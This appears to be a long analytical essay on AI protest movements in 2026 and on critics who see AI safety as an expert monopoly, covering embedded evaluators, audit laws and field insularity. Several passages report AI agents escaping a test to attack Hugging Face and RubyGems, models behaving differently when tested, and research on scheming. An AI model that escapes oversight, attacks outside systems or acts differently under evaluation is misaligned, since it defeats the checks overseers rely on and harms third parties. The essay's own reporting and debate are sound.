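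### PauseAI, Stop AI and Pull the Plug

The protest groups do challenge that power. PauseAI, founded in 2023 by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, wants a temporary halt to the development of frontier models and has groups in 17 countries. It does not allow illegal protests. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says this rule is why Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024.

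Stop AI opposes artificial general intelligence altogether and is best known for civil disobedience. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, living on vitamins and electrolytes. Anthropic did not respond. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes Reichstadter's earlier protests, including 28 hours he spent on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

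Stop AI is also hostile to much of the AI safety movement. One of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, and called the chair of Anthropic's oversight trust a murderer. Another protester shouted at an event with Bengio. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from a senior member of Stop AI. The group had itself warned the authorities, saying he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague.

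Pull the Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, cares more about who makes decisions about AI than about what they decide. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group says on its *About Us* page that it is not against AI but wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which juries of ordinary people "informed by experts" would make binding decisions about AI. This demand is closer than any other in the AI dispute to Beck's idea of democratised technology.

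The group uses direct action. In the autumn of 2026 three members interrupted a dinner at a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. They filmed themselves with a banner while people wrestled them out of the door. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender named Emma, had never done anything like it. According to the Guardian's account, republished as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, the group has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry.

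### From King's Cross to Downing Street

PauseAI's first British protest, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind. A PauseAI protest in summer 2025 drew a few dozen. In late February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly after the march where people discussed their fears in small groups.

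The marchers had come for very different reasons. One illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", and others worried about the water that data centres use. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe, but his main worry was still Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco in March and again on 11 July, when about 400 people came. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports the group's only demand, that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. The demand is clever because it answers the companies' usual excuse, that stopping alone is useless, with a promise they could make at once. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said "I think so" in January when a journalist asked him about a collective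 pause.

The protests continued through the autumn. On 21 November hundreds of people marched from the BBC to Downing Street with placards such as "Just don't build AGI" (News, *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026). Pull the Plug planned a national march for 5 December, followed by a meeting to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. The group's *Let People Control AI* calls this citizens' assembly the first major one in Britain. On 2 December Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic.

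Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, points out that AI safety advocates call the danger urgent but are reluctant to take drastic measures. That reluctance is consistent with believing their own warnings. Someone who fears extinction has good reason to avoid tactics that would make it more likely, and PauseAI thinks lawbreaking would do that. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it would let the companies portray the whole movement as criminals.

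Recent events give him some support. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat, and PauseAI had to publicly condemn all violence. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. But peaceful lawbreaking is different from arson. In August Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance, apparently the first person jailed for direct action against AI, and the occupiers of Wyhl had also broken the law.

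### What activists take from the fight over GM crops

In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in several AI protests, looked for precedents in campaigns against earlier technologies to answer people who say that nobody can hold back a technology as useful as electricity. He thought electricity was the wrong comparison because individual tinkerers developed it without rich corporations or an arms race behind them. He looked instead for technologies with powerful commercial or military backers whose opponents feared a disaster.

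His most detailed case is genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. In the mid-1980s hardly any Europeans knew what they were. The BSE crisis came to a head in March 1996, just as the first GM crops arrived, and scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly the following February. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Some governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients under pressure from campaigners, and in 1999 Europe in effect stopped approving new GM crops. Activists also destroyed experimental fields, often in secret, which made trials more expensive. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

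Harrison then estimated how much protest had contributed to this and other outcomes. Each estimate is the probability of the outcome with protests minus the probability without them. For example, if the halt on GM crops had a 60% chance with protests and a 20% chance without them, the estimate would be 40 percentage points.

| Outcome | Points credited to protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's tighter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
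| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment in cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |

Harrison acknowledges that these are educated guesses. He spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians, but he spent only two to four hours on each of the other cases and warns that he may have missed important factors in them. He also chose cases in which a technology had met resistance and protest might have mattered. These cases can show that protesters sometimes win, but not how often, because he did not count the campaigns that failed.

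Some of his reasons for optimism have also weakened. In 2023 he judged that AI companies were lobbying less hard than the biotechnology industry had, which spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By the spring of 2026, Leading the Future alone claimed to have raised $140 million in less than a year. He thought the main obstacle was that no politicians in power wanted a pause, which has changed a little now that Senator Bernie Sanders warns of extinction.

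The GM case is also an uncomfortable model because neither BSE nor Dolly had anything to do with GM crops, and scientists broadly agree that the approved ones are as safe to eat as other food. Harrison accepted this when a reader raised it, but he was studying whether protests work, not whether the protesters were right. Beck had said that the social effects of a risk definition don't depend on its scientific validity. The movement against GM crops won largely because people were upset about BSE and Dolly, so a victory for PauseAI would not show that AI is dangerous.

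### Was 2026 a trigger event?

In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in 2025, researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, listed five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a good story, resources and a political opening. A trigger event is a shocking incident that makes the danger vivid. They gave Chernobyl as an example and thought AI had not had one, and even Hinton's warning about the end of humanity had dropped out of the news.

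Harrison distinguishes a trigger event, which sets off public protests, from a warning shot, which demonstrates that a technology could do great harm. Three Mile Island was both, while the cloning of Dolly the sheep was only a trigger event.

The distinction helps explain the incidents of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a warning shot, showing that AI systems could get out of a test and attack strangers. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled afterwards to about 100 a week, then reached 681 in the week Coxon resigned. "Suddenly the message clicks," said Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI in Britain. Coxon's prediction brought in nearly seven times as many volunteers in a week as the attack had, although people might have ignored him if the attack hadn't come first.

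This was a small trigger by the standards of the nuclear disputes. The November march in London drew hundreds of people, about as many as the February march, which took place before any of this happened. The Hanover march after Three Mile Island was over a hundred times as large. Signing up to volunteer is easier than marching, and some of the September recruits may not have done anything yet.

It is also doubtful that movements need a trigger event. The winegrowers at Wyhl and their supporters occupied the planned reactor site because the state wanted to build near their vineyards, four years before Three Mile Island and eleven before Chernobyl. The nearest equivalent in AI is a data centre. In Scotland, where companies plan at least 21, the supporter list of a charity that campaigns for the countryside grew from 400 to 4,000.

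### The argument over a mass movement

Scottish conservationists and people who fear that AI could cause human extinction both want fewer data centres, and the movement disagrees about whether they should join forces. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued against building a popular movement at all. His first objection is that nobody knows which policies will still be useful in two years. Many experts once proposed a limit on the computing power used in training. If campaigners had rallied people around it, the limit would now be out of date, but their supporters might see any change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but AI campaigners have no comparable way to tell whether the risk of extinction has gone down.

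Leicht also expects more popular causes to take over an AI safety movement, and he fears that such a movement would damage existing support for AI regulation. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that if donors had organised that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists on copyright.

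The opposite view is that politics will go ahead with or without the AI safety movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will pass something on AI eventually, and that organised groups will shape it. A 2025 poll found that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, concludes that campaigners must take "side roads" through jobs, children and data centres. Leicht would use the same poll to predict that these campaigners will never get back to extinction risk.

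Both men have evidence on their side. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words, but this is the kind of embarrassment Leicht warned about. The industry could also easily call Pull the Plug fake because its backer is anonymous. But the quiet approach has not done well either. Britain set up an institute to test models, but Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, and in September 2026 he told the companies to police themselves.

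Leicht's objection about changing policies is weaker against some demands than others. A limit on computing power goes out of date, but a citizens' assembly or a promise to pause if everyone else does would make sense for any generation of models. His objection about capture is harder to answer. If the data centres moved to somewhere with plenty of water and no neighbours, most of the Scottish campaigners would have what they wanted, but the risk of extinction would be the same.

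### Can lay people judge the danger?

Leicht sees "a huge epistemic gap" between the small group who think they are on the inside and everyone else, and he doubts that people without the background can contribute much on existential risk. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, says he could explain it to his parents. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks technical experts underestimate the public and are sometimes rude about it.

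They partly mean different judgements. Few people can estimate how likely a future model is to deceive its makers, and experts disagree so widely that it's unclear whether anyone can. But someone who accepts that the chance is at least a few per cent can judge whether a company should be allowed to take that risk, much as a passenger can refuse to jump a drawbridge without knowing how the car works. This fits Harrison's advice that protesters should talk less about a 10% chance of extinction and more about the injustice of a few executives deciding for everybody.

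Many protesters don't claim to judge the danger independently. Chris, a 33-year-old at the November march, admitted that his fears sounded like science fiction, but told a reporter that many experts were giving the same warning. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes two others who also spoke of extinction. These marchers were repeating one group of experts to oppose the companies, which is reasonable, but they brought no knowledge of their own. The people probing the cooling systems of Scottish data centres and filing freedom of information requests are closer to Beck's "small, private alternative experts", though they are learning about water and electricity rather than the risk of extinction.

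A citizens' assembly tries to avoid this problem by giving ordinary people time and good advice before they decide. Its members could hear from both Bengio and LeCun and ask each what would change his mind. But somebody has to choose the speakers and write the briefing papers. An assembly that heard mainly from people who already work on AI safety would probably come to share their view of the danger, while one briefed mainly by Meta engineers might well be reassured.

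## The case that AI safety is a new expert monopoly

Anyone who briefs a citizens' assembly on existential AI risk will probably have learned about it from the AI safety movement, because few other people study it. Critics see this as the beginning of an expert monopoly, which could arise without anyone acting in bad faith. In its strongest form, their case is that a small group of people who know one another train the specialists, pay many of them, forecast the danger and design the tests for it. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies also began appointing members of this group as their official examiners.

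### How the field recruits and trains

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues call this group an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the team chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting money into the field. She had long noticed a tight cluster of like-minded people at AI events and wanted to know how the money would affect their influence. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt that November, but the community kept growing.

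The researchers examined four activities: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Through career advising and web forums, the community recruits people and tells them which jobs matter. Forecasters estimate when AI will surpass people and how likely a catastrophe is, which can make the work look urgent. AI safety researchers write papers, often for readers who already accept the premises. Prizes draw newcomers to problems the community has chosen. In 2022, for instance, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund invited disagreement by offering up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI, but the fund decided which arguments were worth paying for.

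Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what she has read, and spends her free time on forum posts about making AI models safer. Nobody deceives her, but people who share one outlook have supplied her reading, career advice and idea of a good argument, and she may one day advise a minister.

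The study makes a good case that such a community exists and has members throughout the industry, universities and policy organisations, but it can't show that they are wrong about AI. Glaciologists also learn from other glaciologists, and that doesn't make them wrong about glaciers melting. However, predictions of extinction are harder to check than a glaciologist's model, which can be compared with measurements of the ice. The five researchers chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study doesn't show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields.

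Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, supply part of the missing comparison. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics and mixed work, and traced who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within a category. Safety authors worked with other safety authors 73.5% of the time, and ethics authors with other ethics authors 68.2% of the time, so both groups are closed, safety only slightly more so. 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two groups.

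The sorting relied on keywords, and just over half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the headline figure probably overstates the gap. The sample also contained slightly more pure ethics papers (2,959) than pure safety papers (2,874). People in AI safety therefore have no monopoly on studying the harms of AI in general, and any monopoly they have concerns catastrophe.

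The critics also form a small circle. Ahmed's study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and one of its editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. Many of the papers had been hard to get published, and the editors thought mainstream reviewers disliked criticism of powerful people in computing. AI safety researchers used to make a similar complaint about academics who dismissed them as cranks.

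### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) worry more about the moral assumptions behind the term "existential risk" than about the field's social habits. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's first papers. It combines the beliefs that people should be free to become something more than human, that the best future has the largest total well-being, and that the far future should often outweigh the present.

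Bostrom's definition follows from these beliefs, because it counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By this definition, people who lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without any major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, and so would people who wiped themselves out in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find it strange to put these two outcomes in the same category.

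Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that these beliefs are rare. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of elitism when they call the field elitist. They mean that it influences decisions and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce such a group. Most of its members work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a disproportionate share of their funding comes from millionaires and billionaires.

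Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual moral view may still be correct. Their objection also has less force against the simplest version of existential AI risk, in which a machine kills everyone. A Catholic farmer and a transhumanist programmer would both object to that without needing a theory of the far future.

A farmer and a programmer might disagree sharply about how much to sacrifice to prevent human extinction. Suppose an expensive measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The farmer counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today, so for him the measure saves 8,000 lives on average. The programmer also counts future people. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity stays on Earth, and by that count the measure saves ten billion lives on average. An expert who recommends the measure as plainly worthwhile may be relying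 on the second calculation without saying so. Beck made a similar complaint about acceptable levels of lead.

### Money and jobs

In late 2025 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that the foundation Coefficient Giving had spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on non-profits, universities and individual researchers preparing for transformative AI. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and has close ties to effective altruism. Donors with similar views also pay for much of the training of new researchers, including the MATS programme, whose acceptance rate is almost as low as Harvard's. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism.

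This is a small sum by the industry's standards. The political network Leading the Future says it has raised money faster than Coefficient Giving spends it on AI. But in a small field, it can be enough to determine what people study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, became fashionable partly because Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers liked it.

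People also move between the companies, the donors, the evaluators and the government. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. By late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. Transformer reported that he was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board and joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, came from Google DeepMind.

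The innocent explanation for these ties is that for years hardly anyone else had the skills. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled the ties in good faith. But people who have read the same books and worked in the same offices may overlook the same things, and adding more of them does little to fix that.

Evaluators who share a blind spot can all miss the same danger, which nuclear engineers call a common-cause failure. If each of four evaluators misses one danger in five and their mistakes are independent, all four miss the same danger only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If half of each evaluator's misses instead come from a blind spot that all four share, they all miss about 10% of dangers, some sixty times as many. These numbers are invented, but the same effect means that a company that hires four evaluators from one circle gets a weaker check than it would from four independent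 ones.

The field's publishing habits could make such blind spots hard to notice. Many researchers post their work on the forum LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. New members of the Alignment Forum have to win the trust of existing ones, and moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers why they avoided the usual academic venues, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

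### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier outside tests were very informal. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR felt it had to explain that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, without the right to share its findings with outsiders or the access a proper evaluation would need.

METR's position is very different now. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with more access and editorial independence than outside evaluators had before. By the autumn it was investigating incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* collects its proposals for analysing a company's internal incidents and assessing whether the company's AI agents could get away with serious harm. For critics of expert power who follow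 Beck, METR is a very clear example of the problem because it proposes how to measure the danger and then does much of the measuring, even if it does both jobs well.

After Amodei and Altman promised in September to let evaluators work inside their companies, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and payment that never depends on their findings. They also wanted companies to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints.

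Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them. Other evaluators have less access. The biosafety non-profit SecureBio, for example, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

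A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms for three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish | If the company refuses something |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its own assessments. Anthropic can ask to remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | METR can describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it agrees |
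| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods, and employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how the refusal limits its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | A report on released models only, minus non-public information OpenAI wants removed | Transluce can appeal to executives and to a board committee, which gets the full report |

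The companies chose the evaluators in every case. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members Transluce sends and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more. Transluce openly states both facts in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and promises to report each request and whether OpenAI granted it. Under these terms Transluce can object to OpenAI's decisions, but a member of the public who thinks the evaluators are asking the wrong questions has no formal way to say so.

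Who pays for an evaluation depends on the evaluator. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and desks from OpenAI, but no money. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, while the non-profits in its planned pilots would use their own funds. Those funds often come from the donors who pay for the rest of the field.

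Accenture is outside the movement's social circle, which should help with shared blind spots. But it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and the Forum's signatories wanted to exclude evaluators with that kind of tie. The evaluators who don't need Anthropic's business mostly come from the movement. A government could pay for an evaluator independent of both the movement and the companies, but so far the companies have mostly had to choose evaluators tied to one or the other.

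A similar doubt applies to Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks like contract work and passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He welcomes the four agreements but says they fall short of what Altman promised in September.

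Other researchers agree with him. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

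An employee who wants to help the evaluators may also worry about her job. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

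### Auditors in the White House accord and in state law

The White House accord of 29 September encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which leaves the choice of auditor to the company. CNBC reported that nobody had settled how evaluators should be paid, how much access they should have or whom they should report to. OpenAI presented its four agreements as keeping its promise under the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, a citizen who disagrees cannot go to court.

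Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish its findings. A bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and it has to act on at least some of what they find.

Illinois has gone beyond voluntary promises with an audit law, SB 315. A company that is legally required to have an audit can't simply call it off when it expects a bad result. But the requirement doesn't make the auditor independent. Large companies have long had to publish audited accounts, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning millions from Enron as a consultant. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and restricted the consulting they could do for the companies they audit.

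California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let anyone report their misconduct. Outsiders could use this to object to a dishonest auditor, but it wouldn't help someone who thinks an honest auditor has examined the wrong danger.

All these schemes create demand for auditors of catastrophic risk, and most people who can currently do that work belong to the AI safety movement. If governments write the movement's tests into law, a newcomer with a different idea of the danger will have to pass those tests first. The German nuclear critics who became official advisers never dominated their field to the same degree.

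### What the specialists reply

Beck himself insisted that people can't see modern dangers without experts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. Until recently, outsiders usually tested the finished model shortly before release. Such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development, and models sometimes behave differently when they notice they are being tested. So someone has to look inside the company while the model is still in training.

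Apollo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it seems correct. It supports giving access to people with the right skills, but it doesn't follow that the same people should decide how much danger is acceptable. A few statisticians or aviation inspectors could probably also learn the work.

A second answer is that a field whose members disagree this much can't be a monopoly. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 people in the field what mistakes it had made. They mainly complained that it relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI pursues hidden goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which researchers often saw what they hoped to see. The institute's researchers, who work in the field themselves, warned of groupthink in a small,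 overlapping set of authors, which is nearly what the critics say.

This answer is partly right, because the quarrels are real and some concern the quality of the evidence. But most participants agree that the danger is serious enough to spend a career on, and people who don't agree tend to leave or never join. Participants can disagree about much else without questioning that premise, just as people at many church councils disagreed about doctrine but all believed in God.

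The specialists can also point to their publications as evidence that the companies have not captured them. METR and Redwood's reports on the Hugging Face attack were not good publicity for OpenAI. In September, three outsiders, including Von Arx, reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May. Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed this attack.

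Critics of AI safety often accuse it both of serving the AI companies and of controlling how everyone thinks about catastrophe. The reports that embarrassed the companies are good evidence against the first accusation but not the second, because people who define a danger gain authority when they catch someone causing it.

Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* describes a community with members from many countries and disciplines whose influence on government is unclear. That influence looks weak in the United States, since no federal law requires AI companies to follow an evaluator's advice. If the community had power like that of the old Atomic Energy Commission, OpenAI would have needed its approval to release Astra.

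The movement has had more success with its vocabulary. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described some 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Twenty years ago, only a few philosophers and programmers used that phrase about AI. Beck would have taken this influence seriously, but it is still some way from an expert monopoly, because a judge will also hear OpenAI's experts and the companies decide what most evaluators can see.

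### Ways to open the field

One proposal is to stop treating catastrophe as the core of AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the research and found much work on practical problems in present systems, such as models that fail on unusual inputs. They argue that presenting the field as mainly about extinction puts off people who could contribute. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further, arguing that any project meant to reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety, whether the harm is extinction or a biased hiring program.

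*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) records the complaint that ties to effective altruism made AI safety ideologically uniform and shut out other voices, and says that the field has since widened to include governance and system safety. A wider range of people would help with shared blind spots. But redefining the field could also hide the problem, since a department can hire ten researchers on bias and leave the same few people in charge of estimating the chance of extinction.

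In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles to change how safety researchers handle evidence, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Where full openness would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, researchers would disclose their evidence at one of four levels. Journals, funders and companies could score papers against the code. It would make researchers' claims easier for other people to check, but it wouldn't certify any AI system as safe.

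Navaie's first results suggest that the field needs something like this. He examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten is a very small sample, but finding none would be unlikely if more than about 28% of all such papers had outside verification. Nine of the ten included a substantial discussion of their limitations, so the authors weren't hiding their doubts. Navaie coded the papers alone and plans a larger study with a second coder.

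A researcher who adopts the code alone will publish more slowly than rivals who don't, which Navaie treats as a coordination problem. AI companies give the same reason for not pausing. One of the main complaints against the field is that a handful of donors pay for much of it. But this means the donors could solve the researchers' problem more easily than the companies can solve theirs, by making verification a condition of their grants.

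His code would let more people check the evidence, but most of them would still be specialists. Cremer and Kemp want to involve the wider public. They would separate the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having, and put policies to deliberative bodies of ordinary citizens. Experts who reject the public's moral intuitions would have to give strong arguments for doing so. An evaluator's job would end with reporting, say, a 2% chance of disaster, and other people would decide whether to accept that risk.
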